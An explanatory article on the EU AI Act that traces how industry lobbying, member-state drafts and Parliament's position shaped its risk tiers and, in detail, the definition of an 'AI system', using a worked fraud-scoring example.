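# Industry lobbying and the definitions of prohibited, high-risk and general-purpose AI in the EU AI Act

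## How the AI Act works and how its text was negotiated

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, in which the member states' governments sit, adopted it in 2024 and amended it in July 2026. The Act covers anyone who brings an AI system onto the EU market, wherever they are based, and foreign companies whose systems produce output for use in the EU. These rules appear in the scope article in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act that includes the latest changes.

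The Act sorts AI systems by the risk of what people do with them, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels. At the top are nine prohibited practices:

- harmful manipulation
- exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting that a particular person will commit a crime
- scraping faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases
- emotion recognition in workplaces and schools
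- using biometric data to deduce protected characteristics
- live biometric identification by police in public places
- since 2 December 2026, generating sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material

The next category is high-risk systems. The Commission's examples include CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery. Limited-risk systems face only transparency requirements. All other systems are minimal-risk, and the Act places almost no requirements on them. A separate set of rules covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, based on how capable the model is.

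A provider's duties under the Act depend heavily on its definitions. The provider of a recruitment tool just inside the high-risk category has a long list of duties, most of which would not apply if the tool fell just outside it. The company that made the tool is usually the first to apply the definition. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, a provider that thinks its system is not high-risk, even though the system appears on the Act's list of sensitive uses, writes down its reasons, registers the system and goes ahead. The authorities can ask for the file later. Legislators acknowledge how much depends on single terms. In the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, they call the notion of a "safety component" "crucial for the classification of certain AI systems as high-risk".

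### From product to duty

The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* is a checklist for companies checking whether they have a high-risk system. The sequence below follows it and adds the bans, the transparency duties and the rules for models. The fines are the current maximums, from the amended penalty articles in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. Each maximum is a fixed sum or a share of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

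| Step | Question | If yes | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is it an "AI system", and within the Act's scope? | Go to step 2. If no, the rules for AI systems do not apply. | None |
| 2 | Is the use a prohibited practice under Article 5? | No one may sell or use the system for it. | €35 million or 7% |
| 3 | Is it a safety component of a product under listed EU safety laws, or such a product itself, and does the product need an outside body's approval? | High-risk | €15 million or 3% |
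| 4 | Is its intended purpose in Annex III, the list of sensitive uses? | High-risk, unless the exemption in Article 6(3) applies | €15 million or 3% |
| 5 | Does Article 50 apply, for example because the system generates content? | Transparency duties, such as marking the content as AI-made | €15 million or 3% |
| Separately | Is it a general-purpose AI model? | Documentation duties, and more for models with systemic risk | €15 million or 3% |

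Step 1 excludes much ordinary software. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Recital 12 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) excludes programs that only execute rules written by people. The law therefore covers a program that has learned from old tax returns to flag suspicious new ones, but not a tax calculator with fixed formulas. The scope article also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes and systems built solely for scientific research. Open-source systems are exempt unless they are high-risk or fall under the bans or the transparency rules.

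Most of the compliance work under the AI Act concerns high-risk systems. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act* (2022), a law firm's chart of the original draft, lists the duties article by article. The provider needs a risk management system, data of adequate quality, technical documentation, automatic logs, information for users, human oversight, and adequate accuracy and cybersecurity. It also needs a quality management system and a conformity assessment, the formal check that the system meets these requirements. The 2026 amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

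Taylor Wessing's chart also shows the fines that the Commission first proposed, which were up to €30 million or 6% of turnover at the top level and €20 million or 4% at the next. The final law raised the first and cut the second, which widened the gap between the maximum fines for banned practices and for breaches of the high-risk rules. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is now €700 million for a banned practice and €300 million for a high-risk breach. In both cases, the percentage exceeds the fixed sum once turnover passes €500 million. Small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two figures, so a start-up with a turnover of €5 million risks at most €350,000 for a banned practice. Anyone who gives the authorities misleading information can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

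General-purpose models have their own line in the table because a model is a trained component that other companies build into products, not yet a system. Its provider has to keep technical documentation. The list of annexes on the page of EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency, indicates that the provider also has to give information to the companies that integrate the model. Providers have further duties for models that pose a "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models. The Commission imposes the fines on model providers, and under the European Commission's *Article 101* the Court of Justice of the EU can cancel, reduce or increase them. Member states are mostly responsible for penalties for AI systems. A chatbot company that trains its own model can therefore have duties for both the model and the product built on it.

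### Who owes the duties, and from when

If a small firm develops software for ranking job applicants and a supermarket chain uses it, the firm is the provider because it develops the system and places it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. The supermarket is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority and not just for private purposes. Most of the duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider. If the supermarket had built the system for its own use, it would be both provider and deployer, because the Act treats first use in-house ("putting into service") much like a sale.

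Whether the tool is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions for use, sales and promotional material, public statements and technical documentation. The ranking tool may fall under Annex III because the firm's brochure offers it for recruitment, but the same sorting method would not if the brochure offered it for sorting warehouse stock. Providers therefore have some influence over how their systems are classified through how they describe them.

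Classifying a system by its intended purpose works less well for a chatbot, which has no single purpose. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* sets out two readings. A provider can argue that failing to prevent a use is different from intending it, so most of the responsibility moves to the deployer who uses the chatbot for, say, job applications. A regulator can answer that a provider whose acceptable-use policy mentions a high-risk use has acknowledged that use as a function of the system. The regulator's argument gives providers a reason to say as little as possible about such uses, or to rule them out in writing.

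When the Act starts to apply to a system or model depends on its "placing on the market", which means making it available in the EU for the first time, in the course of business and with or without payment. The Act does not cover research, testing and development before then, except for tests in real-world conditions.

### The stages of the text

Commission officials wrote the first draft of the AI Act. They had published a White Paper, a public discussion document, in 2020. The Commission presented the proposal on 21 April 2021 (Pingen, 2023, *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*). Outsiders can lobby officials at this stage, but officials draft the text internally and the public receives the finished proposal.

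Parliament and Council then each prepared a version. In the Council, national officials negotiate, and the government that holds the six-month presidency drafts the compromises. The Council's version, the "general approach" of 6 December 2022, followed months of internal talks. Wilson Sonsini's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022) called it broadly more business-friendly than the proposal, with a slightly narrower definition of an AI system and an extra layer in the high-risk test. Very little of the Council's negotiation happens in public. A Parliament research briefing by Del Monte (2025), *Understanding trilogue*, cites a description of the Council's traditional way of working as "searching for agreement outside the public eye".

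Parliament is the most open of the three institutions. A member called the rapporteur leads work on the file, committees usually meet in public, and the full chamber votes on amendments that anyone can read. Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act on 14 June 2023. CICERO's *AI Act*, a short research-centre note, attributes the large changes in that text to the spread of generative AI since the proposal.

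Outsiders cannot follow the next stage, the trilogue, in the same way. It is an informal negotiation between Parliament, Council and Commission on a single text. The EU treaties do not mention trilogues, yet most EU legislation now passes through them, and the institutions held 973 such meetings between 2019 and 2024. The rapporteur leads for Parliament, the presidency speaks for the governments, and the Commission attends as what The Parliament Magazine calls "a mediator of sorts". The negotiators work from a four-column table. Three columns hold the positions of the institutions, and the fourth holds the compromise wording, which is revised as the talks proceed. According to Del Monte, staff handle technical points in separate meetings, alongside the political ones and other contacts between the two sides. Governments also circulate informal, non-binding position documents called non-papers.

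Parliament's negotiators have to report back to their committee after each meeting, and this is the only public forum where the talks are described while they are going on. *Transparency of EU informal trilogues through public feedback in the European Parliament*, Brandsma's academic study of how much information these reports provide, calls the promise of transparency "unfulfilled" in its subtitle. ClientEarth, a campaign group with a stake in more disclosure, complains in *Transparency of the EU legislative process* (2025) that the public sees only the opening positions and the final outcome. Parliament's own researchers largely support that complaint. Del Monte notes that the rules of procedure do not provide for publishing the content of negotiations, and cites an EU court ruling (case T-540/15) that the reports to committees do not make up for the lack of transparency, because there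 are no detailed and uniform minutes.

The trilogue on the AI Act ended on 9 December 2023 after three days of talks, according to the Council of the EU's press release *Artificial intelligence act* (2023). The Council added the compromise text to that release only eight weeks later, on 2 February 2024. This gap makes it harder to trace where a phrase in the law came from. If the phrase also appears in the Council's 2022 position, the governments had at least backed it before the trilogue began. If it appears in none of the three opening versions, the published drafts cannot show who proposed it, and the evidence has to come from leaks, press reports or documents that an institution releases on request.

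The formal votes changed little, since any amendment would have reopened the deal. Parliament voted on 13 March 2024 and the Council decided on 21 May (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024). The Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024 and entered into force on 1 August, with most of its rules to apply later in stages.

Arguments over the definitions then moved to the Commission's guidelines. In February 2025 the Commission issued guidelines on the prohibited practices and on the definition of an AI system. Draft guidelines on high-risk classification followed on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the legal deadline. The Commission writes these documents, consults interested parties and takes input from the member states through the AI Board. A company that lost an argument in 2023 could therefore make it again during the consultations.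 The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the consultation on the high-risk draft would run until 23 July 2026, with a final version due by the end of the year.

Guidelines do not bind the courts, and the European Commission (2026) states in its draft high-risk guidelines that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Still, Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, expect the guidelines to influence how regulators judge a system, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard writes that national authorities are "expected to follow" them. Under the amended penalty article, member states must also take the guidelines into account in their rules on fines. A company that departs from them may win in court years later if it is willing to litigate.

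Legislators amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The European Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025 and said, in a page of questions and answers, that it was responding to implementation problems that had come up in consultations that year. Parliament approved the amended text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council approved it on 29 June, and the regulation has been in force since 27 July.

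The Omnibus moved quickly largely because the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* describes the Commission's late guidelines as a key factor in the fast timetable, and reports that more than 110 EU-based businesses were among those lobbying for a two-year pause. The Omnibus took eight months from proposal to publication, compared with about 39 for the original Act, so outsiders had about a fifth of the time to read the drafts and respond.

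## What the lobbying records show and what they can prove

Companies, campaign groups and foreign governments can lobby at every stage from the first draft to the guidelines. Most of what the public knows about it comes from the EU's Transparency Register, the meetings that members of Parliament declare, papers that authorities release under freedom-of-information rules, and replies to public consultations. These records are fairly good evidence of who sought access and, in some cases, of what they asked for, but much weaker evidence that the requests changed the law.

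### The four kinds of record

The Transparency Register is a public database that organisations join before they meet members of Parliament. It holds their addresses, finances and stated goals. *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues, 2023) points out that most of the disclosure is voluntary, with little oversight, and that it is hard to find out which laws an organisation is trying to change.

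The register is more useful for tracking spending. *Byte by byte*, a November 2023 study by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, puts the technology sector's lobbying budgets at €113 million, up from €97 million in 2021. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a research organisation critical of large corporations, puts the combined lobbying budgets of Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft at more than €35 million in 2025. These totals cover EU technology policy in general, so they cannot show how much was spent on the AI Act.

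Records of declared meetings are more specific. Since 2019, members of Parliament in key positions on a law, such as the rapporteur, have had to publish their meetings with lobbyists. For other members, this was optional while Parliament was working on the Act. An entry usually gives a name and a subject, but little about what the lobbyist wanted.

Freedom-of-information requests can fill that gap by producing the position papers, emails and minutes themselves, though only from the Commission and some governments, not from members of Parliament. Corporate Europe Observatory used such requests to get the Swedish government to release papers that Google, Microsoft and Meta had sent to member states during the 2023 trilogue. Meta's 134-page paper imitated the negotiators' four-column table and put "Meta's suggestion" in the column meant for the compromise text, with reasons for rewording dozens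 of articles. But the documents released depend on who asks. The group was mainly looking for lobbying by large American technology companies, so its collection probably underrepresents other industries.

Consultation replies avoid that problem because all respondents answer the same questions, including those who later fail to get what they asked for. The Commission's consultation on its White Paper ran from 20 February to 14 June 2020 and drew 1,216 replies. But it closed ten months before the first draft of the Act, so respondents could not comment on the wording of its definitions.

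### Who got the meetings

*The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for Corporate Europe Observatory, counted 1,012 meetings on AI that members of the European Parliament had held with 551 different lobbyists and declared by 16 January 2023. Companies accounted for 39% of the meetings and trade associations for 17%, so business had 56% in total. Public authorities accounted for 15%, and academic bodies and civil society groups for 13% each.

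Google had the most meetings, with 28, followed by the European consumer organisation BEUC with 18, Microsoft with 14 and Siemens with 12. The ten organisations with the most meetings accounted for about 13% of the total, and three of the ten were civil society groups. The corporate majority therefore came mostly from the many companies and associations that had one or a few meetings each.

The corporate share was higher in 2023, and higher still among the Commission's senior officials. The 2023 percentages are from Corporate Europe Observatory, which rounds them down.

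| Who declared the meetings | Period | Meetings on AI | With companies and trade associations | With civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of Parliament | 2019 to 16 January 2023 | 1,012 | 56% | 13% |
| Members of Parliament | 2023, to 12 October | 277 | 66% | About 10% |
| Commissioners and senior officials | 2023 | 97 | 86% | 12% |

Lobbying meetings in Parliament peaked at 67 in March 2023, the month the two lead members proposed treating systems that write complex texts without human oversight, such as ChatGPT, as high-risk. Meetings with the Commission peaked in June and July, just after Parliament had settled its position and the trilogue had begun. Lobbyists went to whoever could change the text next. The timing of meetings is hard to interpret as evidence of influence, because a controversial proposal attracts lobbyists whether or not they go on to change it.

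The counts also have large gaps. No member of the far-right Identity and Democracy group had declared a meeting on AI, although two were required to, and some other members declared theirs only after Schyns contacted them. Members' assistants do not have to declare anything. One assistant told Schyns that assistants and political advisers "do the drafting" and that successful lobbyists know it. The gap is larger for the Council, because national diplomats in Brussels do not have to declare their meetings and many member states have no register of them. Yet Facebook told the Commission in October 2021 that it was in touch with member states about the Act, according to minutes of the meeting.

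The total of 1,012 undercounts contacts with Parliament because some members did not report their meetings. It also overcounts lobbying on the AI Act, because Schyns included every meeting that mentioned AI or was linked to AIDA, a parliamentary committee on AI in general. The corporate share could be too high or too low, since nobody knows whether those members met more companies than the members who reported.

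Even an accurate share would be hard to interpret. There are more companies than consumer groups, and companies have to comply with the law, so an equal split isn't an obvious benchmark. Members also choose whom to meet. The centre-right European People's Party and the liberal Renew group held 61% of the meetings with industry and 23% of those with civil society. The Greens and the Left held nearly half of the civil society meetings and 13% of the industry ones. If lobbyists mostly meet members who already agree with them, the meetings may have little effect on whether those members later vote in their favour.

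Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate influence, and in *Byte by byte* it compares technology companies to tobacco companies and wants lawmakers to keep them at a distance. Its counts are still useful because it explains how it made them and publishes the data, but its conclusions need more caution. In February 2023 Schyns wrote that it was "already clear" that the EU would postpone the question of general-purpose AI, and called this a win for Big Tech. Four months later Parliament voted for duties on the large models behind chatbots, and the final Act has a separate set of rules for them. Schyns also admits that secrecy in the Council makes it hard to establish what the lobbying did there, but concludes that it "certainly appears to have had the desired effect" because the text moved in the direction companies had asked for.

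### The expert group of 2018–2019

Some companies could advise the Commission more directly than through meetings, as members of the high-level expert group on AI it set up in June 2018. The group produced ethics guidelines in April 2019 and policy and investment recommendations that June. According to Schyns, the first draft of the Act drew heavily on the group's advice.

Nearly half of the 52 members of the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI represented businesses, including Google and IBM. Nine members from universities and civil society had funding ties to large technology companies. For example, Andrea Renda held the Google Chair of Digital Innovation at the College of Europe, and the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi joined a short-lived Google advisory council during his term. Both have said they saw no conflict of interest, and the Commission did not consider such ties serious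 enough to exclude anyone.

Thomas Metzinger, an ethics professor who sat in the group, said that "red lines", or non-negotiable limits on AI, disappeared from its text, and he called the result "ethics-washing". Google's representative reportedly proposed copying a phrase from the company's ethics guidelines into the recommendations. Both accounts concern the group's documents, and it is less clear how much of this carried over into the law. The Commission's 2021 proposal did contain red lines, including outright bans on uses such as social scoring.

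### Attempts to measure influence

Researchers often judge lobbying by preference attainment, which is how close the outcome comes to what a group wanted. Peer-reviewed studies that do this for the AI Act are hard to find. The closest work covers only what each group wanted.

Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, analysed replies to the 2020 consultation. They excluded private citizens, organisations outside the EU and anyone they could not identify, which left 505 replies, about 40% of them from business. Respondents had rated six worries about AI, such as discrimination, and six possible legal requirements, such as human oversight, from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). The researchers averaged each set of six ratings and used regression to compare groups of respondents.

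| Group | Concern about AI | Support for strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic bodies | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, such as trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses wanted looser rules than everyone else, but they still rated mandatory requirements as important. There was no statistically significant difference between technology companies and other companies on this. The gap between businesses and everyone else was wider in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector. Business interests therefore did differ from those of others, but less than accounts of a fight over whether to regulate at all suggest. None of the twelve questions covered how to define AI or a high-risk system, and companies that accepted strict duties in principle could still try to keep their own products outside them.

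Two master's theses try to connect the same consultation to the law. In *What Survives Legalisation?*, a Leiden thesis, Lake (2026) analysed 326 position papers. A rule-based program picked out the sentences that expressed a view, about 9% of the total, and sorted them by theme, such as innovation or fundamental rights. Lake grouped the papers into six clusters by what they emphasised, then measured how similar each cluster was to the White Paper and to the final Act. From the White Paper to the Act, similarity fell most for the industry-oriented and innovation-oriented clusters and least for the cluster that emphasised technical governance, such as standards and certification.

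Lake's explanation is "institutional filtering". A binding law has to set out who must do what, so demands that already have this form survive, while general appeals to innovation or ethics are dropped, whoever makes them. This is a plausible alternative to the idea that companies captured the process, but Lake makes no causal claim, and the method can't show which explanation is right. It compares themes without recording which side a paper took, so a paper calling for a narrow high-risk category could score the same as one calling for a broad category. Companies were also among the most prominent members of the technical governance cluster, so a loss for the industry-oriented cluster was not necessarily a loss for industry.

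Loehr's 2022 Lund thesis, *Language at the Heart of Lobbying Dynamics*, also used computer-assisted text analysis and found that the smaller coalition of civil society groups had more success than expected. The thesis predates the Council's and Parliament's positions, so it cannot cover the changes those institutions made.

Suresh and colleagues developed a method that could in principle work on a much larger scale. They collected position papers from the websites of 2,558 lobby groups, along with speeches and amendments by members of Parliament. A language model summarised the texts, and a second model turned each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program then looked for the closest match between each member and each group. They tested it on pairs with a known link, where one had retweeted the other or the two had declared a meeting. Given one linked pair and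 one pair without a known link, the best version ranked the linked pair higher about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

That is well above chance, but it leaves many false alarms. The study covers the Twitter accounts of 666 members and 1,676 lobby groups, or about 1.1 million possible pairs, of which 8,754 had a retweet between them. At the chosen threshold, the method flags 32.5% of the pairs with a retweet and 5% of those without. By a rough calculation, that is about 2,800 pairs with a retweet and 55,000 without, so only one flagged pair in twenty would have a retweet. Some of the rest may well agree without ever having retweeted each other, but a match is mainly a reason to read the two documents.

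The study covers 2014 to 2019, before the AI Act existed, and it leaves out individual companies, so Google's own papers would not be in it. According to the study, a match is also not proof of influence. The peer-reviewed version, *Discovering Lobby-Parliamentarian Alignments through NLP* (Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues, 2024), adds that members sometimes meet lobbyists they disagree with, to understand the other side, and that many do not disclose their meetings at all.

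*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms through which companies can gain control over regulation, including lobbying, officials moving into industry jobs, funding of research and hype about the technology. The researchers found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles from several countries. They state that they do not measure how much capture occurs, and their data could not support such a measurement. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles drawn from a set that researchers had shared with each other, but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters articles from a systematic search. Two people labelled each article, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100 before settling their differences by discussion. Lobbying also counts as a mechanism of capture on this list whether or not it succeeds. The list is more useful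 as a guide to what to look for than as evidence about any particular clause.

Research on other EU digital laws gives some reason to look closely at definitions. *Shifting battlegrounds*, a study of the lobby papers from two consultations on the EU's data protection law, found that firms first tried to influence what the law would cover and only later turned to the more specific interests of other stakeholders.

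### Five checks on a claim of influence

None of these data sets can show who changed a particular phrase in the AI Act. Finding that out requires comparing the drafts of each definition with the lobbying requests. The weaknesses of the existing evidence suggest five checks.

1. Is there a documented request? A declared meeting shows contact, while a position paper, letter or set of minutes shows what someone wanted. It also matters who is behind the document. In September 2022 the network Allied for Startups signed an industry letter against the proposed rules on general-purpose AI. Its sponsors include Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, although it says that it forms its positions with its member associations. Several letters may therefore represent fewer separate interests than they appear to.

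2. Does the wording match? A distinctive phrase that appears in both the request and the law is stronger evidence than a general move in the same direction. Similar vocabulary is not enough. Suresh and colleagues give the example of a speech in favour of the Privacy Shield, a data-transfer agreement with the United States, and a position paper against it. Their program rated the two as very similar until they added a step to detect contradictions. Two texts can also match because both borrowed from a third, such as an international standard.

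3. Did the request come before the change? The date to compare is that of the first draft with the new wording, which may be earlier than the first news report. On 13 October 2023 Microsoft sent governments a paper arguing that the Act should cover only the most capable foundation models. Four days later the press reported that negotiators were considering a special tier for such models. On those dates alone, Microsoft seems to have suggested the idea. But Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the company had inside knowledge of the talks and was adapting to a plan that already existed.

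4. What else could explain the change? Governments have aims of their own. In 2023 France wanted lighter rules for foundation models partly because it hoped to build up its own AI company, Mistral, and American companies wanted lighter rules too. Lawmakers may also be fixing an unworkable draft, or responding to other groups that asked for the same thing. Companies can even get what they want without asking, a possibility that *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) examines through a survey of interest group leaders in eight European political systems.

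5. Which requests failed? A company that proposes changes to dozens of articles, as Meta did, will probably see some of them in the final text by coincidence. The successes mean little without the failures. Microsoft, for instance, told the Council's Czech presidency in 2022 that the Act did not need a specific section on general-purpose AI, and the Act now has one.

Only the third check can rule out a request on its own, because a request made after the change can't have caused it, though the same company may have asked earlier in private. If a request passes the first three checks, it may have influenced the change. How likely that is depends on how well the rival explanations fit and how often the same company asked and got nothing. A missing document is weaker evidence against influence, especially for changes made in the Council, where a diplomat can adopt a lobbyist's wording without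 either of them having to record the conversation.

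## The definition of "AI system"

Narrowing the definition in Article 3(1) takes products out of the bans, the high-risk duties and the transparency duties at once. Insurers, banks, technology companies and the US government asked for a narrower definition than the Commission proposed in 2021. The final definition is narrower in some respects, but the clearest success for an industry came later, in guidelines that do not bind the courts.

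### One tool, built in two ways

Suppose a benefits office wants software to pick out claims for fraud checks. The software checks whether the claimant has recently changed bank accounts and whether another claimant uses the same address. In the points tool, officials assign 3 points to a recent account change and 4 to a shared address, and the program flags every claim with 7 points.

In the regression tool, a computer sets the weights. The office gives it thousands of old claims that investigators have labelled as honest or fraudulent, and logistic regression, a standard statistical method, finds the weights that fit them best. The result might be this formula for the probability of fraud:

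p = 1 / (1 + e^−(−4 + 1.5a + 2b))

Here *a* is 1 if the bank account has changed and 0 if not, and *b* is 1 if the address is shared and 0 if not. The probability is about 2% for a claim with neither fact, 8% with only the new account, 12% with only the shared address and 38% with both. If the office flags every claim above 30%, the two tools flag the same claims. Their weights are also in the same proportion, and the tools differ only in whether the weights were chosen by people or derived from data.

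Tools of this kind can do harm. Schyns gives the example of SyRI, which the Dutch government used to detect benefit and tax fraud and which breached the European Convention on Human Rights. A wrongly investigated claimant suffers the same harm even if officials chose the tool's weights by hand.

### From a list of techniques to a test of inference

The 2021 proposal defined AI by how developers had built it. According to GALA's *European Commission publishes draft regulation on artificial intelligence*, an AI system was software that used at least one technique listed in Annex I and generated outputs, such as predictions or decisions, for human-defined objectives. JD Supra's *Proposed AI Regulation* lists the three groups of techniques: machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and statistical approaches. The regression tool clearly fell under the third. The points tool arguably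 fell under the second, which included expert systems (programs that apply rules written by specialists).

Slovenia, which held the Council presidency in the second half of 2021, circulated a new draft that November. It kept Annex I but added that the system must infer how to achieve its objectives through learning, reasoning or modelling. This made it doubtful that the points tool still met the definition, since it only adds up points from a fixed table. The draft also widened the definition by replacing "software" with "system". In comments published by the Council of the EU, one government had warned that "software" might not cover AI built purely into hardware.

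The Czech presidency went further in July 2022. It deleted Annex I, removed statistical approaches as a separate group and required systems to have some autonomy. The Council adopted a version of this in December. The wording, reproduced in Chancel's *Scope*, covers systems that infer how to achieve objectives "using machine learning and/or logic- and knowledge based approaches".

The Council position kept regression in the law but moved it from one group of techniques to another, since a recital lists logistic regression among the methods of machine learning. The points tool was no longer covered, because another recital excludes systems that use rules defined solely by people.

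Parliament's text of June 2023 covered any machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy and can generate outputs for "explicit or implicit objectives". It did not mention techniques or inference. Because any technique counts, the adopted wording is broader than the Commission's definition, apart from the reference to autonomy. Schyns had described an earlier draft as narrower than the Commission's. Under the article alone, even the points tool might qualify, although according to a recital the definition should distinguish AI from simpler software.

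The final definition combines the two positions, taking the machine-based system, autonomy and explicit or implicit objectives from Parliament's text and the test of inference from the Council's. It also includes the words "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", which mean that a system may keep learning in use but does not have to. The techniques remain only in recital 12, which lists both machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as ways of enabling inference.

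| Version | What makes something an AI system | Points tool | Regression tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Software built with a technique listed in Annex I | Arguably covered | Covered |
| Slovenian draft, November 2021 | A system that infers how to achieve objectives, using an Annex I technique | Doubtful | Covered |
| Council position, December 2022, based on the Czech drafts | A system with some autonomy that infers how to achieve objectives, using machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches | Not covered | Covered |
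| Parliament position, June 2023 | A machine-based system with varying autonomy that can generate outputs | Arguably covered | Covered |
| Final Act, 2024 | A machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs | Not covered | Covered |

So the legislators narrowed the definition's coverage of software that follows rules written by people, but they never clearly excluded the statistical methods that the financial industry most wanted removed.

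### The requests for a narrower definition

Insurers were among the first to object. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Insurance Europe publishes its response to the European Commission consultation* (2021), the trade association Insurance Europe complained that the proposal went well beyond the definition of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and would cover statistical methods that insurers already used. The response was public by September 2021, before the Slovenian draft and so early enough to have influenced it. But the final changes did not resolve the complaint, because legislators stopped listing statistical approaches separately but still covered models that learn from data.

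The evidence on Google is second-hand. Schyns quotes Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, as saying that the narrow definition in the Council position was exactly what Google had long wanted. The Google paper of July 2022 that Schyns obtained is about general-purpose AI. Bryson may well be right about the company's view, but her remark is not evidence of what wording Google proposed or when.

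The US request is much better documented. EURACTIV's *The US unofficial position on upcoming EU Artificial Intelligence rules* (2022) reported that the US government had sent a non-paper to the Commission and to officials in some EU capitals. The document dates from October 2022, although Schyns places it in September. The confusion probably comes from the title of the U.S. government's *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* (2022), which comments on drafts the Czech presidency had circulated the month before.

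The US government welcomed the Czech changes but wanted the Council to narrow the definition further. It warned of "over-inclusiveness", arguing that the text still included systems "not sophisticated enough to merit special attention", such as hand-crafted rules-based systems. It suggested moving the characteristics of AI from a recital into Article 3, where they would carry more legal weight, and adopting a definition as specific as the one in US rules on federal agencies' use of AI.

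That American definition lists alternatives, including systems that learn from data, systems that solve tasks requiring human-like perception or planning, and systems designed to "think or act like a human" or to act rationally. It would probably have excluded the points tool, but the regression tool could still have qualified because it learns from data. None of the list's distinctive phrases appears in the final Act.

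The dates also limit how much of the Council's text can be attributed to the paper. When it appeared, the word "infers" had been in the Council's drafts for almost a year, and the Czech presidency had already dropped Annex I. EURACTIV reports that the US had sent EU lawmakers similar feedback in March 2022, early enough to have influenced the Czech drafts but not the Slovenian one. The closest match to the paper is the Council's recital on rules defined solely by people, which addresses the American complaint about rules-based systems. But the exclusion stayed in a recital, and insurers had objected to the breadth of the definition a year earlier.

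The rest of the non-paper shows how much the US was asking for at once:

- a wider exemption for foreign governments that cooperate with EU authorities, and not only on law enforcement
- an individual risk assessment for each high-risk system, with a right of appeal for companies
- lighter duties for the original makers of general-purpose AI
- stricter conditions on access to source code, and stronger protection of trade secrets
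- a role for "like-minded international partners" in a group advising the AI Board, and openness to American technical standards
- confirmation that a film can disclose deepfakes in its credits

It got some of this. The final Article 2(4) exempts foreign authorities working under "international cooperation or agreements", which is looser than the original proposal's requirement of formal agreements. But the exemption still covers only law enforcement and judicial cooperation. As with Meta's long paper, a few partial matches are weak evidence of influence.

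EU governments had their own reasons to reopen the definition. One put scope and the definition of AI first in its written comments, because agreement on the rest depended on them. The comments, also published by the Council of the EU, were due by 26 October 2021, a month before the Slovenian draft.

### Ordinary software or an invitation to litigate

Bryson objected that the Council's definition made it "way too easy to argue at length in court" that a system is not AI. Hertie School's *Joanna Bryson comments on potential implications of AI definition* reports that she had already criticised calls to limit the term to "complex" machine learning, or to reasoning that people ordinarily consider intelligent, in *Wired* in March 2022. She feared a lack of oversight but also warned against making the definition too broad.

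Suppose the benefits office trains the regression tool, rounds the weights to 3 and 4, and has officials approve them as a fixed table. Its lawyers could then argue that people defined the rules. A claimant's lawyer could answer that people had only copied what the computer learned. The 2021 list would have left much less to argue about, because the office had used a listed technique. CEPS (2023), a Brussels think tank, similarly argued for a broad definition, on the grounds that a narrow one rewards companies for choosing a simpler technique to stay outside the law.

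Critics reply that the 2021 definition covered ordinary software. The Center for Data Innovation's *More Than Meets the AI* (2021) suggests that all software is ultimately based on logic or knowledge, and points out that a program with one basic linear regression would count as AI. *How VADER is your AI?* (2024), which scores definitions of AI on their fitness for regulation, likewise finds that recent proposals affect mathematical and statistical techniques that are not AI.

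The definition's breadth mattered less than this suggests. Under the 2021 proposal, a shop's regression model for forecasting umbrella sales would have counted as an "AI system", but a minimal-risk one with almost no obligations attached. The definition matters mainly for sensitive uses such as benefits, credit and hiring, where a simple model can do as much damage as a complicated one.

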